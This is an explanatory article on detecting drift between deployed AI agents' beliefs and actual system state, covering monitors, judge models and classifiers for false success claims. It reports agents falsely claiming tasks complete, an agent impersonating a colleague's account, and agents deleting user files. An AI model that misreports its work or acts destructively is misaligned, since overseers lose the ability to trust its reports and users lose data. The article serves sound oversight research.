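# Runtime drift detection for deployed AI agents: checking what agents believe against the actual state of the system

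## What is compared: actual state, records and agents' beliefs

Runtime drift detection for AI agents means checking, while the agents work, whether their beliefs about a system are true. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Some agents finish within an hour, while others work for months, for example maintaining a code repository or following customers' complaints. A long-running agent relies on many beliefs it formed earlier, such as which tasks are done, which files exist and what the other agents are doing. Some of these beliefs become false and others were wrong from the start, yet the agent's reports can still look normal.

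*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to the wrong colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, although the chat worked and the message had gone out.

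### The parts of a long-running deployment

The language model turns text into text and keeps nothing between calls. The rest of the agent is software that engineers call the harness. Wang and colleagues describe the harness as building the model's input, calling tools, tracking state, and scheduling checks and recovery. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness). On each pass through the loop, the model reads its context window (the text the harness gives it) and may answer with a tool call, a structured request such as a database query. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

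In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the context window holds every message, every file the agent reads and every command output, and according to Anthropic's *best practices* it fills up fast. Agents that run for weeks therefore need storage outside it. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, writes plain Markdown files to the agent's workspace, and according to its *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) distinguishes memory, which persists, from context, which the software selects from memory and other sources for a single decision. A correct note in a memory file therefore has no effect on a step if the software leaves it out of the context for that step.

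*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists kinds of persistent state besides memory: task ledgers, permissions, credentials, open commitments, audit records and state that several agents share. There are also the logs that the harness and outside services write, and the messages that agents send one another.

Many deployments also have a layer that tracks the agents themselves. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft protocol for discussion in which each agent sends short status events and a periodic heartbeat to a server. If the heartbeats stop, the server marks the agent unreachable, whatever it last reported about itself. This doesn't check whether the agent's beliefs match the actual state of the system. The agent in the simulated company would have sent its heartbeats on time and been listed as waiting for input, which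 is a legitimate status. The protocol's rule for agents that make no progress might eventually have caught the delay, but not the misaddressed message that caused it.

### An invented example

The example used throughout is an invented small online shop that runs three agents. The orders agent changes and ships orders in a database. The billing agent charges and refunds customers through an outside payment provider. A coordinator hands tasks to both and writes a daily report for the owner. The three agents share a status file with 200 checkable claims: 90 about orders, 70 about payments and refunds, 25 about tasks, and 15 about files, running processes and permissions. Each entry gives a claim, the agent that wrote it and the time, for instance "order 4411 awaits shipment (orders agent, 09:00)".

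### State, record and belief

The actual state is what is true in the systems the agents act on, such as which database rows and files exist, which processes are running, what permissions are set and which messages have been sent. A record is any stored trace of that state or of actions on it, such as a log, a receipt or the shop's status file. A record can be wrong or out of date.

Whether data counts as actual state or as a record depends on the claim being checked. If the claim is that the database marks order 4411 as shipped, the database row is the actual state. If the claim is that the parcel has left the warehouse, the same row is only a record, and a clerk may have filled it in too early. A deployment therefore needs a source of truth for each kind of claim, meaning a system whose data is treated as final. Feng and colleagues separate each agent's local state from a system state that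 covers task progress, shared results, resource status and failure records. Agents receive much of that system state only as entries written by another program, so it counts as a record until somebody has checked it.

A belief is what an agent states, has written in its memory or assumes when it acts; the term does not imply inner experience. Agents need beliefs because they cannot see the whole system at once. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) models an agent as unable to observe the true state of its environment directly, so the agent maintains a belief state and plans from it. *SoK* (2025), a study of trust and authorization in agents, treats this belief as a probabilistic inference from limited evidence.

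A checker cannot read an agent's beliefs directly. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that current architectures have no separate component for belief. The models do contain signals related to truth, but these overlap with much else and are unreliable when instructions change. The checker therefore has to rely on three kinds of outward sign. It can ask the agent whether order 4411 still awaits shipment. It can read the agent's memory or the entries the agent wrote in the status file. Or it can infer the belief from an action. For example, booking a courier for order 4411 implies that the agent believes the order still stands.

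The signs of what an agent believes can conflict. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later event silently invalidates an earlier memory, separately tests whether the agent recognises that the old belief is out of date, rejects a question that presupposes it, and acts on the new situation unprompted. *BASIS* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that work for users with mistaken beliefs. An agent may correctly infer the user's belief when asked, but still follow the mistaken instruction to the letter. Likewise, the orders agent could answer that order 4411 is cancelled and still book the courier an hour later. When the signs conflict, the action deserves the most weight because it changes the system, although a single action may be a slip. A slip is a less plausible explanation for eighty-one turns of waiting for Alex Turner. Asking the agent what it believes may also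 prompt it to look the matter up and so change the belief under test.

### Belief beside the other forms of state

Sharma and Shah's architecture reconciles four forms of state. Intended state comes from the goal and its success criteria, and authorized state comes from policy decisions, permissions and budgets. Observed state comes from telemetry, the measurements that running software emits. Resulting state records the outcome. If observed state departs from authorized state, the controllers cancel, isolate or escalate. If the result fails the success criteria, they may retry or choose a fallback. The architecture is a proposal without empirical results.

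All four forms of state can be in order while an agent's belief is wrong. Suppose the shop owes the customer of order 4390 a refund of 40 euros. The intended state is that the customer has the money, and the authorized state is one refund of 40 euros. Telemetry shows one call to the payment provider, which timed out. The provider's ledger shows one refund of 40 euros, so the result is also correct. But the billing agent saw only the timeout and believes that the refund failed. The four forms of state give no reason to act until the agent refunds the customer a second time. Comparing the agent's belief as a fifth item, early enough, can prevent that second refund. The architecture comes close to including this comparison, since its description lists stale and contradictory context among the runtime's failures and includes a warning against treating context as inherently correct.

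### A definition of drift

Take a list C of checkable claims. Let S(c, t) be the actual value of claim c at time t, and B(a, c, t) the value that agent a takes it to have. The mismatch set of agent a at time t is

M(a, t) = { c in C : B(a, c, t) ≠ S(c, t) }

restricted to claims on which the agent has a belief at all. Having none is ignorance, a separate problem.

The mismatch set gives no duration. Work on remote sensors supplies one. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, considered a monitor that estimates the condition of a distant machine from occasional updates. An ordinary error count charges the monitor the same for every moment in which it is wrong, so an hour of overheating that the monitor takes for normal running costs no more than sixty scattered minutes of error. The age of the last update has the opposite fault, because it keeps growing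 even when the estimate is right. Their measure combines the two:

Δ(t) = (t − V(t)) if the estimate is wrong at time t, and 0 otherwise

where V(t) is the last moment at which the estimate was right. For an agent's belief that was false from the outset, the clock can start when the agent formed it.

Drift is a difference that lasts after the agent could have corrected it, so each claim needs an allowance d(c), the time an agent needs to learn of a change by its ordinary means. The drift set is then

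D(a, t) = { c in M(a, t) : t − V(a, c, t) > d(c) }

Maatouk and colleagues list a time threshold of this kind among the variants of their measure. In the shop, a customer cancels order 4411 on the website at 09:40. The orders agent reads the database every half hour, so the allowance is 30 minutes. At 10:00 the difference is 20 minutes old and does not yet count as drift. If the agent still believes at 11:00 that the order is awaiting shipment, the difference is 80 minutes old and counts as drift. Suppose the agent is wrong on six of the 200 claims at 11:00, and has been wrong on two of them for less than 30 minutes. The mismatch set then has six members and the drift set has four, or 2% of the list.

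The sensor model assumes that the transmitter observes the machine and tracks the monitor's current estimate through acknowledgements. This assumption does not hold for a checker of agents, which has to find out both the actual state and what the agents believe. Its information about the actual state usually comes from another record.

### Hard cases

Four claims from the shop at 11:00 test the definition. Every difference among them is older than its allowance.

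| Claim | Belief | What it rests on | Actual state | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 4411 awaits shipment | Orders agent: yes | Its own entry of 09:00 | Cancelled at 09:40 | Yes |
| Invoice 208 is paid | Billing agent: yes | A card receipt that belongs to invoice 280 | Paid by bank transfer | No |
| The refund for order 4390 went out | Billing agent: no; coordinator: yes | A timeout; a message from the customer | It went out | Billing agent only |
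| The customer of order 4402 is content | Coordinator: yes | The customer's silence | No observable answer | Undetermined |

The entry on order 4411 was true when the agent wrote it. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing stale memories, points out that such a memory may no longer support a decision but still be valid as a historical record. "Order 4411 awaited shipment at 09:00" is still true, although the undated claim that the order awaits shipment is now false. A repair should therefore add the cancellation and keep the dated entry, since somebody may later need to know why the agent booked a courier.

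Invoice 208 is a harder case because the billing agent is right by luck. A checker finds agreement whether it compares the belief with the receipt or asks the bank. The claim is true, so under the definition it is correct to report no drift. But if the bank reverses the transfer, the agent will go on believing in a card payment that never took place. The fix is to list the basis for the belief as a separate claim ("this receipt belongs to invoice 208"), which is false and can be detected as drift.

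When two agents disagree about a claim that has only one correct answer, a checker can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the actual state. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both may have read the same incorrect record. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), a study of how models annotate the beliefs of two speakers in a dialogue, also distinguishes disagreement from error, counting a belief as false if it disagrees with the ground truth, whether or not it contradicts the other speaker.

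The same study has a separate class for unsupported beliefs, which the ground truth neither confirms nor contradicts. The coordinator's belief that the customer is content belongs in this class. It should count neither as drift nor as a match, because counting it as a match would make a deployment look better the more unverifiable claims its agents produce. Sometimes a related claim can be checked instead, such as "the customer has opened no new complaint". This claim is weaker than the original, so checking it can miss a problem, as in the case of the agent that waited for Alex Turner, where "the message went out" was true.

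### Other things called drift

In infrastructure, configuration drift means that deployed resources no longer match their declared definition. For agents, the configuration includes system prompts, tool permissions and guardrail settings. *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends keeping these in a versioned store alongside infrastructure definitions kept as code. Operators correct configuration drift by changing the deployed system back to match the approved definition, which is right by stipulation, whereas a false belief normally has to be changed to match the system. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) formally separates configuration from runtime state, reconstructing states such as Running, Waiting or Failed from execution events, independently of the configuration's own life cycle. All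 three shop agents could match their approved configuration exactly and still be wrong about order 4411. The two kinds of drift overlap when a belief is about the configuration, for example when the billing agent believes it still has a permission that an operator has withdrawn.

The terms data drift and concept drift come from machine learning. Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, as when the shop begins to receive orders in a new language. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer, as when a new returns policy means that the same request should now be refused. Both are statistical properties of many cases, so detecting them doesn't establish whether a claim about one order is true at 11:00.

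Behavioural drift, a change over time in how an agent acts or how well it works, is the easiest to confuse with false belief. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an index of it with twelve components, including the similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, the order of tool calls, the rate of agreement between agents and the length of outputs. The first 20 interactions set the baseline. The index then runs over windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The confidence component requires data on how often the agent was right, but none of the twelve involves checking a particular claim against the system it concerns. The agent that waited for Alex Turner would probably have scored well on consistency, since it gave the same report for 81 turns, while an agent that discovered its error and changed course might score worse.

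In 847 simulated workflows, Rath found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. The paper's limitations section refers to data from enterprise applications in financial services, but its methods section describes only simulation. The figures show how the model of drift behaves under Rath's assumptions and don't measure the rate of drift in deployed agents.

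## How beliefs come to differ from the state

An agent can form a false belief when it acts, by misreading the result. A true belief can also become false when something else changes the system. The agent can pick up a false belief from a note or another agent, or be mistaken about which system it is working in. A check that catches one of these errors can miss another, so anyone designing a check needs to know the causes.

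### A failed action read as a success

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, on a Windows computer. According to Slashdot, he is not a developer and was experimenting with "vibe coding", in which a person describes the result they want in plain language and leaves the commands to the agent. He asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files in it to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss of his files to 21 July. Gupta published a post-mortem four days later, which WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells step by step.

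| Step | Agent's belief afterwards | Actual state, on Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the current folder | Impossible from inside the folder | The same |
| Create the new folder (mkdir) | The folder exists | Windows created no folder |
| Move all files into it (move *) | The files are in the new folder | Each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before, until one remained |
| Move the files back | The files are there to retrieve | There was no such folder |

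The error began at the second step. Once the agent believed the folder existed, moving the files was sensible. Listing the parent folder right after mkdir would have shown that the new folder was missing before any files were moved. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's own analysis identifies the lack of this "read-after-write" check as the core fault.

The table's account of how the files disappeared is uncertain. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and that AI had helped him with the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, readers objected that the Microsoft page he cites does not describe the overwriting, and that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name. Overwriting should also have left a file with the new folder's name, but one reader found no sign of it in the output. Even the failure of mkdir is an inference,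 since the agent wrote only that the command had "likely failed silently". One reader suggested that the folder existed and that the agent later searched for it in the wrong place.

Under any of these accounts, listing the destination would have helped, because it would have shown whether the folder existed and, after the move, whether the files had arrived. Checking the source folder is a poor substitute. According to one reader's reconstruction, the agent found only subfolders there after the first move, but the files would be missing from the source whether the move had succeeded or destroyed them.

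Sometimes the evidence of failure never reaches the model. Another participant in the discussion had used programming agents whose harness didn't report whether a command had failed, or cut the command's output so short that it was useless.

Conventional software can make the same mistake and pass it on to agents. Ryan Junee's *Eleven Failure Modes from 90 Days of Agent Ops in Production* describes a system of twenty topic agents, four sub-agents and several background programs behind one gateway. One evening the gateway logged eight times that it had started a process, but none of the eight processes was still running. The helper program wrote its log line at launch, and the process died milliseconds later. A watchdog program kept restarting it, and Junee didn't notice for ninety minutes. An agent that read this log correctly would still have formed a false belief. Junee's remedy was to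 have the helper confirm, within two seconds, that the new process had opened its window and its network port.

A check helps only if it tests the right fact. In the same system, an automatic updater approved a new version of the command-line program because its help text still listed every expected option, but every new session then crashed. Elsewhere, tests passed for months while one subsystem used fixed placeholder text instead of calling two other components. The tests checked that each phase advanced, but not that the calls took place.

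### An action that worked but returned an error

Programmers call an operation atomic if it takes effect either completely or not at all. An agent's tool calls often aren't atomic. If the connection breaks before the request reaches the tool, nothing changes. If the tool stops halfway, some of the intended changes are made. If only the reply is lost, all of them are. The last two cases are non-atomic tool failures, which are errors that leave some or all of the intended effect in place. The agent may see the same timeout in all three cases. Given only the timeout, it should treat the outcome as unknown, but if the word "error" appears in its context, it may well record that the action failed.

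Suppose the tool that refunds 40 euros for order 4390 instructs the payment provider, marks the refund as complete in the shop's database, and then emails the customer. If the tool stops after the first step, the customer has the money, but the database still lists the refund as open and no email has gone out. A billing agent that wrongly believes the refund has not been paid will find support for that belief in the database, whereas the provider's ledger would show the payment.

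Whether repeating an operation does harm depends on the operation. Marking an order as shipped a second time changes nothing, a property engineers call idempotence, but a second refund costs the shop another 40 euros. If an agent retries a file move that in fact succeeded, the second attempt fails because the file is no longer in its old location, and the agent may take the new error as confirmation that the first attempt failed too.

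*AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a user's report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, describes an agent in an April 2025 version that kept retrying commands that had worked, often while moving or renaming files. Some of the commands ran twice as a result. The user also noticed that the terminal panel sometimes stayed empty after a successful command and suspected a connection, but couldn't confirm one. The suspicion is reasonable because many commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent can't tell from empty output alone whether a command worked.

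The hidden effect can also be larger than the intended one. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a command that a Codex agent ran to delete a small temporary folder. The command passed through two command interpreters, apparently lost the name of its target on the way, and seems to have deleted everything in the workspace. It timed out after about 14 seconds, which the post cites as a sign that it was processing far more than a small folder. An agent that took the timeout to mean nothing had been deleted would have been wrong about every file it was working on. Both forum posts are reports from single users, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

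### A change after the agent looked

A belief can be correct when it is formed and become wrong when the state changes. The orders agent read order 4411 correctly from the database, but the customer then cancelled it. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a practitioner's essay, describes a real case. The practitioner returned to a project after a month and found a note, accurate when written, saying that fourteen repositories still needed conversion. A two-minute check showed that unrelated work had since emptied some of them and that another project had created new ones missing from the note. Comparing only the totals might have missed these errors, because the emptied and new repositories would partly offset each other.

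*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into seven categories, based on more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, robotics and database tasks. The "Environment" category covers disturbances and changes that the agent does not detect. In the database example, somebody renames columns or adds tables while the agent keeps writing queries from an old copy of the schema. Some of those queries fail, and others return wrong results without any error.

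The category covers more than stale beliefs. It also includes failures where an agent misses a "permission denied" message and continues as if its command had worked, the same error as in the Gemini CLI case. A run can fall into several categories at once. Failures in this category occur in both short and long tasks, but planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. A language model assigned the labels. On a pilot set of 40 runs, it agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.61 among the human annotators.

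In the project note and the database example, the agent or its user had not checked again. *STALE*, the benchmark of silently outdated memories, covers the case where the new information is already in the agent's context. In each scenario, a later remark makes an earlier belief untenable, given ordinary knowledge of the world, but nobody says outright that the belief is out of date. In a direct conflict, the earlier and later remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later remark concerns something else that affects the first fact. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

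To build a scenario, a language model writes the earlier remark and an "attacker" prompt produces the later one. A judge model rejects pairs whose conflict is too obvious, and human experts review the rest. The software then places both remarks among unrelated conversations in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The benchmark's three tests are separate questions. For the cyclist, the first asks whether the user still commutes by bike, the second asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the third asks for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the injury. Another language model grades the answers, and its verdicts matched human judgment in 95.8% of cases.

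| Correct answers, % | Gemini-3.1-pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict, asked directly | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 91.0 |
| Direct conflict, false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct conflict, unprompted | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Propagated conflict, asked directly | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 89.0 |
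| Propagated conflict, false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Propagated conflict, unprompted | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 68.0 |

Models fail most often when a request contains a false premise. Gemini-3.1-pro almost always recognised a direct conflict when asked about it, but rejected the outdated premise in only 30% of cases. This matters for agents because instructions usually contain premises. For example, "Book the courier for order 4411" assumes that the order is still active.

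Separate memory software didn't reliably help. LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question. The problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored that information. The older entries it retrieved for comparison included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first when a question mentioned it. CUPMEM, a prototype from the same paper, checks whether each related older entry is still valid when it stores new information. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although Gemini-3.1-pro without CUPMEM was better at applying the new facts unprompted.

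These scores come from conversations about people's daily lives and from models released by March 2026, so they don't measure error rates for files or databases. But conflicts much like the propagated ones occur in operations. For example, a supplier's notice that its warehouse will close for August invalidates a promised delivery date, even though the notice doesn't mention the order.

### Notes that the agent wrote itself

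At the end of a session, an agent writes a conclusion to a file, perhaps without recording the evidence for it or the time. The next session loads the file first, and the agent treats the conclusion as known and skips the lookup that would have corrected it. If the agent then repeats the conclusion in its closing entry, the file contains the claim twice, which can look like confirmation.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen long-lived agent roles. Each role loads a session-state file at the start of a session and updates it at the end. An audit found that these files were 9 to 122 KB in nine roles and 2 to 3 KB in three roles that had replaced the accumulated journal with a short stub. The first scan missed the largest file because it was in a non-standard directory.

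The clearest evidence of false belief comes from one of the emptied files. In the session when the business cleared it, the agent confidently gave an old status line as its answer three times. The answer was wrong, and each time only checking the actual source corrected it. Clearing a file didn't always end the problem. One role's session-state file shrank to 2 KB, but its status file, which also loaded at every start, had grown to a 66 KB journal of 144 past sessions.

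The report suggests that journal entries stay long because a model imitates the style of the entries it reads, even when its instructions ask for brevity. It also suggests that closing entries are worse because the agent writes them when its context is nearly full, often beyond 300,000 tokens. The report presents this second explanation as an untested theory and acknowledges that the agent also knows most about the session at that point. In another case, an agent role grew hesitant after rereading a list of its past mistakes. This is behavioural drift rather than clear evidence of a false belief, since the list may have been accurate.

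The report acknowledges that the business ran no controlled experiment on harm, used a single family of models and examined its own roles, and that one of the agents under study wrote the text. File size measures how much old material an agent rereads, not how much of it is false. The three wrong answers are therefore better evidence than file size, though they come from one session. *STALE* lends some support from a different setting, where an old entry also often prevailed over a correction stored beside it.

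### Claims that pass between agents

A claim can lose its date or its uncertainty when another agent restates it. At 09:15 the shop's orders agent writes "supplier expects stock for order 4417 by noon, unconfirmed". The coordinator shortens this to "stock for 4417 arrives at noon". At 14:00 the billing agent reads the shorter version, concludes that the goods are in the shop and charges the customer. Each version is close to the one before it, but nothing supports the billing agent's belief that the goods have arrived. None of Junee's eleven cases shows this happening, so this example is based on how summaries work.

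Junee documents a fault in how programs share a record. His system kept a registry with one line for each agent's launch and another for its exit. A cleanup program read the whole registry, removed old lines from its copy and then replaced the file with that copy in one step. If an agent started between the reading and the replacement, its launch line went into the original file and was lost when the copy replaced it. The registry then showed exits for agents with no recorded launch. Replacing a file in one step prevents other programs from reading a half-written version, but it can still erase lines that another program has just added. Junee made the cleanup program take the same lock as the launcher, so that only one of them could write at a time.

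The opposite failure occurs when no agent updates a shared record. The essay on the 474 deleted files also describes eight agents that converted different repositories in parallel. All eight accurately reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document because each assumed the others might be editing it, so the document was out of date as soon as they finished. Reading any single report would not have revealed this.

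A message can also arrive without having its intended effect. In Junee's system, a scheduled reminder meant to start an agent on a task appeared on time in the agent's chat channel. The agent stayed idle because its software ignored messages tagged as notices, and the reminder had that tag. Anyone who saw the reminder in the channel would have assumed that the agent knew about the task. Junee is a single operator who is turning the system into a product, and he doesn't say how often such failures happen, but in most cases he identifies the mechanism and the repair.

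### Mistakes about the environment

An agent can read everything correctly and still be looking at the wrong system. In one web example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a slow page and a pop-up banner lead an agent to assume that it has reached Mark Johnson's profile. The browser is still showing another user's profile (mike_chen), and the agent takes its next actions there. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" was similarly mistaken about whose account it was using.

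An agent can also lack memory of recent work because it was restarted from an old session. Junee once referred to earlier work, and the agent responsible for it had no memory of it. The gateway's routing record pointed to an old session, so the gateway restarted the agent from there, even though the current session, last active three minutes earlier, was intact on disk. The gateway now compares its routing record with the most recent transcript at each health check.

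The simple read that would have exposed the missing folder does not catch mistakes of this kind. Suppose the orders agent has been told that it is connected to a test copy of the shop's database, but an operator has connected it to the live one. The agent cancels ten orders to try out a script, reads the rows back and finds all ten cancelled. The read confirms the change but does not show which database the agent changed. The contents of the rows may not help either, because test databases often hold copies of real orders. The agent would have to read something that identifies the system, such as the server's name, and compare it with a list that somebody maintains outside that system.

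### Which causes leave a trace in a log

A failed command leaves a record if the tool returned an error and the harness stored it. A silent failure leaves no record, and a program that logs its attempts as successes, like Junee's gateway, leaves a misleading record. If the reply to a refund request is lost, the agent's log shows a timeout while the payment provider's log shows a completed refund. Both entries are correct, and the discrepancy is visible only when someone compares them.

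If the world changes after the agent has looked, the agent's own log does not record the change. The website's log, if the website keeps one, shows that order 4411 was cancelled at 09:40. A renamed database column usually causes an error at the next query, but a query that still runs on altered tables can return a wrong answer and leave a normal log entry. Version history shows when the agent wrote a line in its notes, but not when the line became false. If the agent answered without looking anything up, the log of tool calls can at least show that.

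If a date or an expression of doubt is lost when information passes between agents, it can be recovered as long as the deployment keeps the full text of both messages. An overwritten entry may leave a visible gap, such as a recorded exit with no recorded launch, but an update that nobody made leaves no entry. An agent working in the wrong environment can log many successful operations, and these entries look the same as they would in the right environment unless they include a server name, an account or a full path.

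## Why an agent's own report cannot settle the matter

The easiest way to check an agent's belief is to ask the agent. If the shop's owner asks the billing agent whether the refund for order 4390 went out, it will repeat its wrong answer unless it opens the payment provider's ledger, because the only evidence in its context is a timeout. The owner could instead give a second model the transcript and ask whether the agent is right, but that model would see the same timeout. Several studies from 2026 measured how reliable such checks are.

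### How often a claim of completion is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success, an agent's claim that a task is complete when the actual state shows otherwise. The larger of the study's two collections holds 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agents used eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the environment's final state with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

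Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as false claims of success, while phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person labelled 200 of the clear cases by hand and agreed with the wording-based labels in 91.5% of them.

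| Collection | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 48% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. Of all airline and retail runs, about one in ten ended in a false success. False claims may have been rare in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state independently. But the 3% is only 15 cases, and telecom differs from the other domains in other ways too, so Advani makes no causal claim.

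AppWorld, the second benchmark, has tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and automated tests check the state of the apps, so the labels do not depend on the agent's prose. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail" and kept two that sometimes did. By the study's counts, these two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims were false. All 454 reports of failure were correct. A claim of success raised the chance that the task was done only from 24% to 29%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old models, so the finding that 75.8% of failed tasks were reported as successes is weak evidence about current agents.

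In AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. These agents typically read data, changed nothing and declared the task done. On the easiest tasks, they made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

### Asking the agent to check itself

An operator can ask the agent to review its work before reporting. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested this with agents that work in repeated rounds, comparing the agent's own verdict on whether each round had improved the work with that of a separate judge model. In a task where the measure of success was hidden, the agent mistook stagnation for progress at a rate of 0.56, and the judge did so at a rate of 0.44. In a task where anyone could verify success from the work itself, the rates were 0.50 and 0.00. The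 figures are rough because each condition was repeated only three times, but the agent's self-review accepted every claim, even when the work itself contained the evidence needed to check it.

Pressing the agent harder carries a different risk, because a challenge can change the state it was meant to check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work when falsely accused of an error. In some tasks, the correct state is there from the start and is presented as earlier work by the agent or a teammate. In others, the agent first produces the correct state itself. The agent is then accused, and the evaluator scores the state it leaves behind. If the owner tells the billing agent that a completed refund never arrived, the agent may pay it again. Asking it to fetch the ledger entry is safer, but the check then relies on the ledger rather than on the agent's own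 report.

### Asking another model to read the transcript

Many developers use a language model as a judge to read a transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench transcripts. Four of them (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) date from 2024 or early 2025, and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more recent. Each judge worked under five conditions: with the whole transcript, without the agent's last message, with a checklist, with the agent's prose removed, and with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn.

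Every answer yields a suspicion score s for a run. The study's main measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen false success F gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success T, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ · P(s(F) = s(T))

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two false reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false report scores higher in five of the six pairs of one false and one true report, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

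The best judge result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message, and many results were close to 0.5. Simple classifiers reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, on tasks unseen in training. They use counts of words and word pairs, or in AppWorld the sequence of app calls, to learn which patterns go with false success. Each classification takes about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

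The AppWorld comparison is weaker than it looks because that collection contains only failed runs. The classifier's 0.95 therefore measures how well it separates agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which the status field already does. The judges' best score, 0.54, doesn't show that they did badly either. They had to say whether each task was complete, and a perfect judge would have answered "no" with equal confidence every time and scored 0.5.

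The tau2-bench result is closer to what an operator needs, although the labelling could have helped the classifier. Every false success contained a completion phrase by definition, while a true success did not have to. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most useful terms, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier that never saw the last message still scored 0.92 on an easier split of the data. But when Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their average scores were only 0.66 to 0.70. The simpler classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, but somebody has to check the actual state to produce those labels.

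Advani also simulated sending the most suspicious 10% of runs to a human reviewer. The classifier's selection included 72% of all false successes, and half of its alarms were false. The best judge found 13%, with a precision of 58%. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the two methods evidently faced different mixes of runs. Flag rate times precision divided by recall gives the share of false successes in a test set:

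- classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%
- judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

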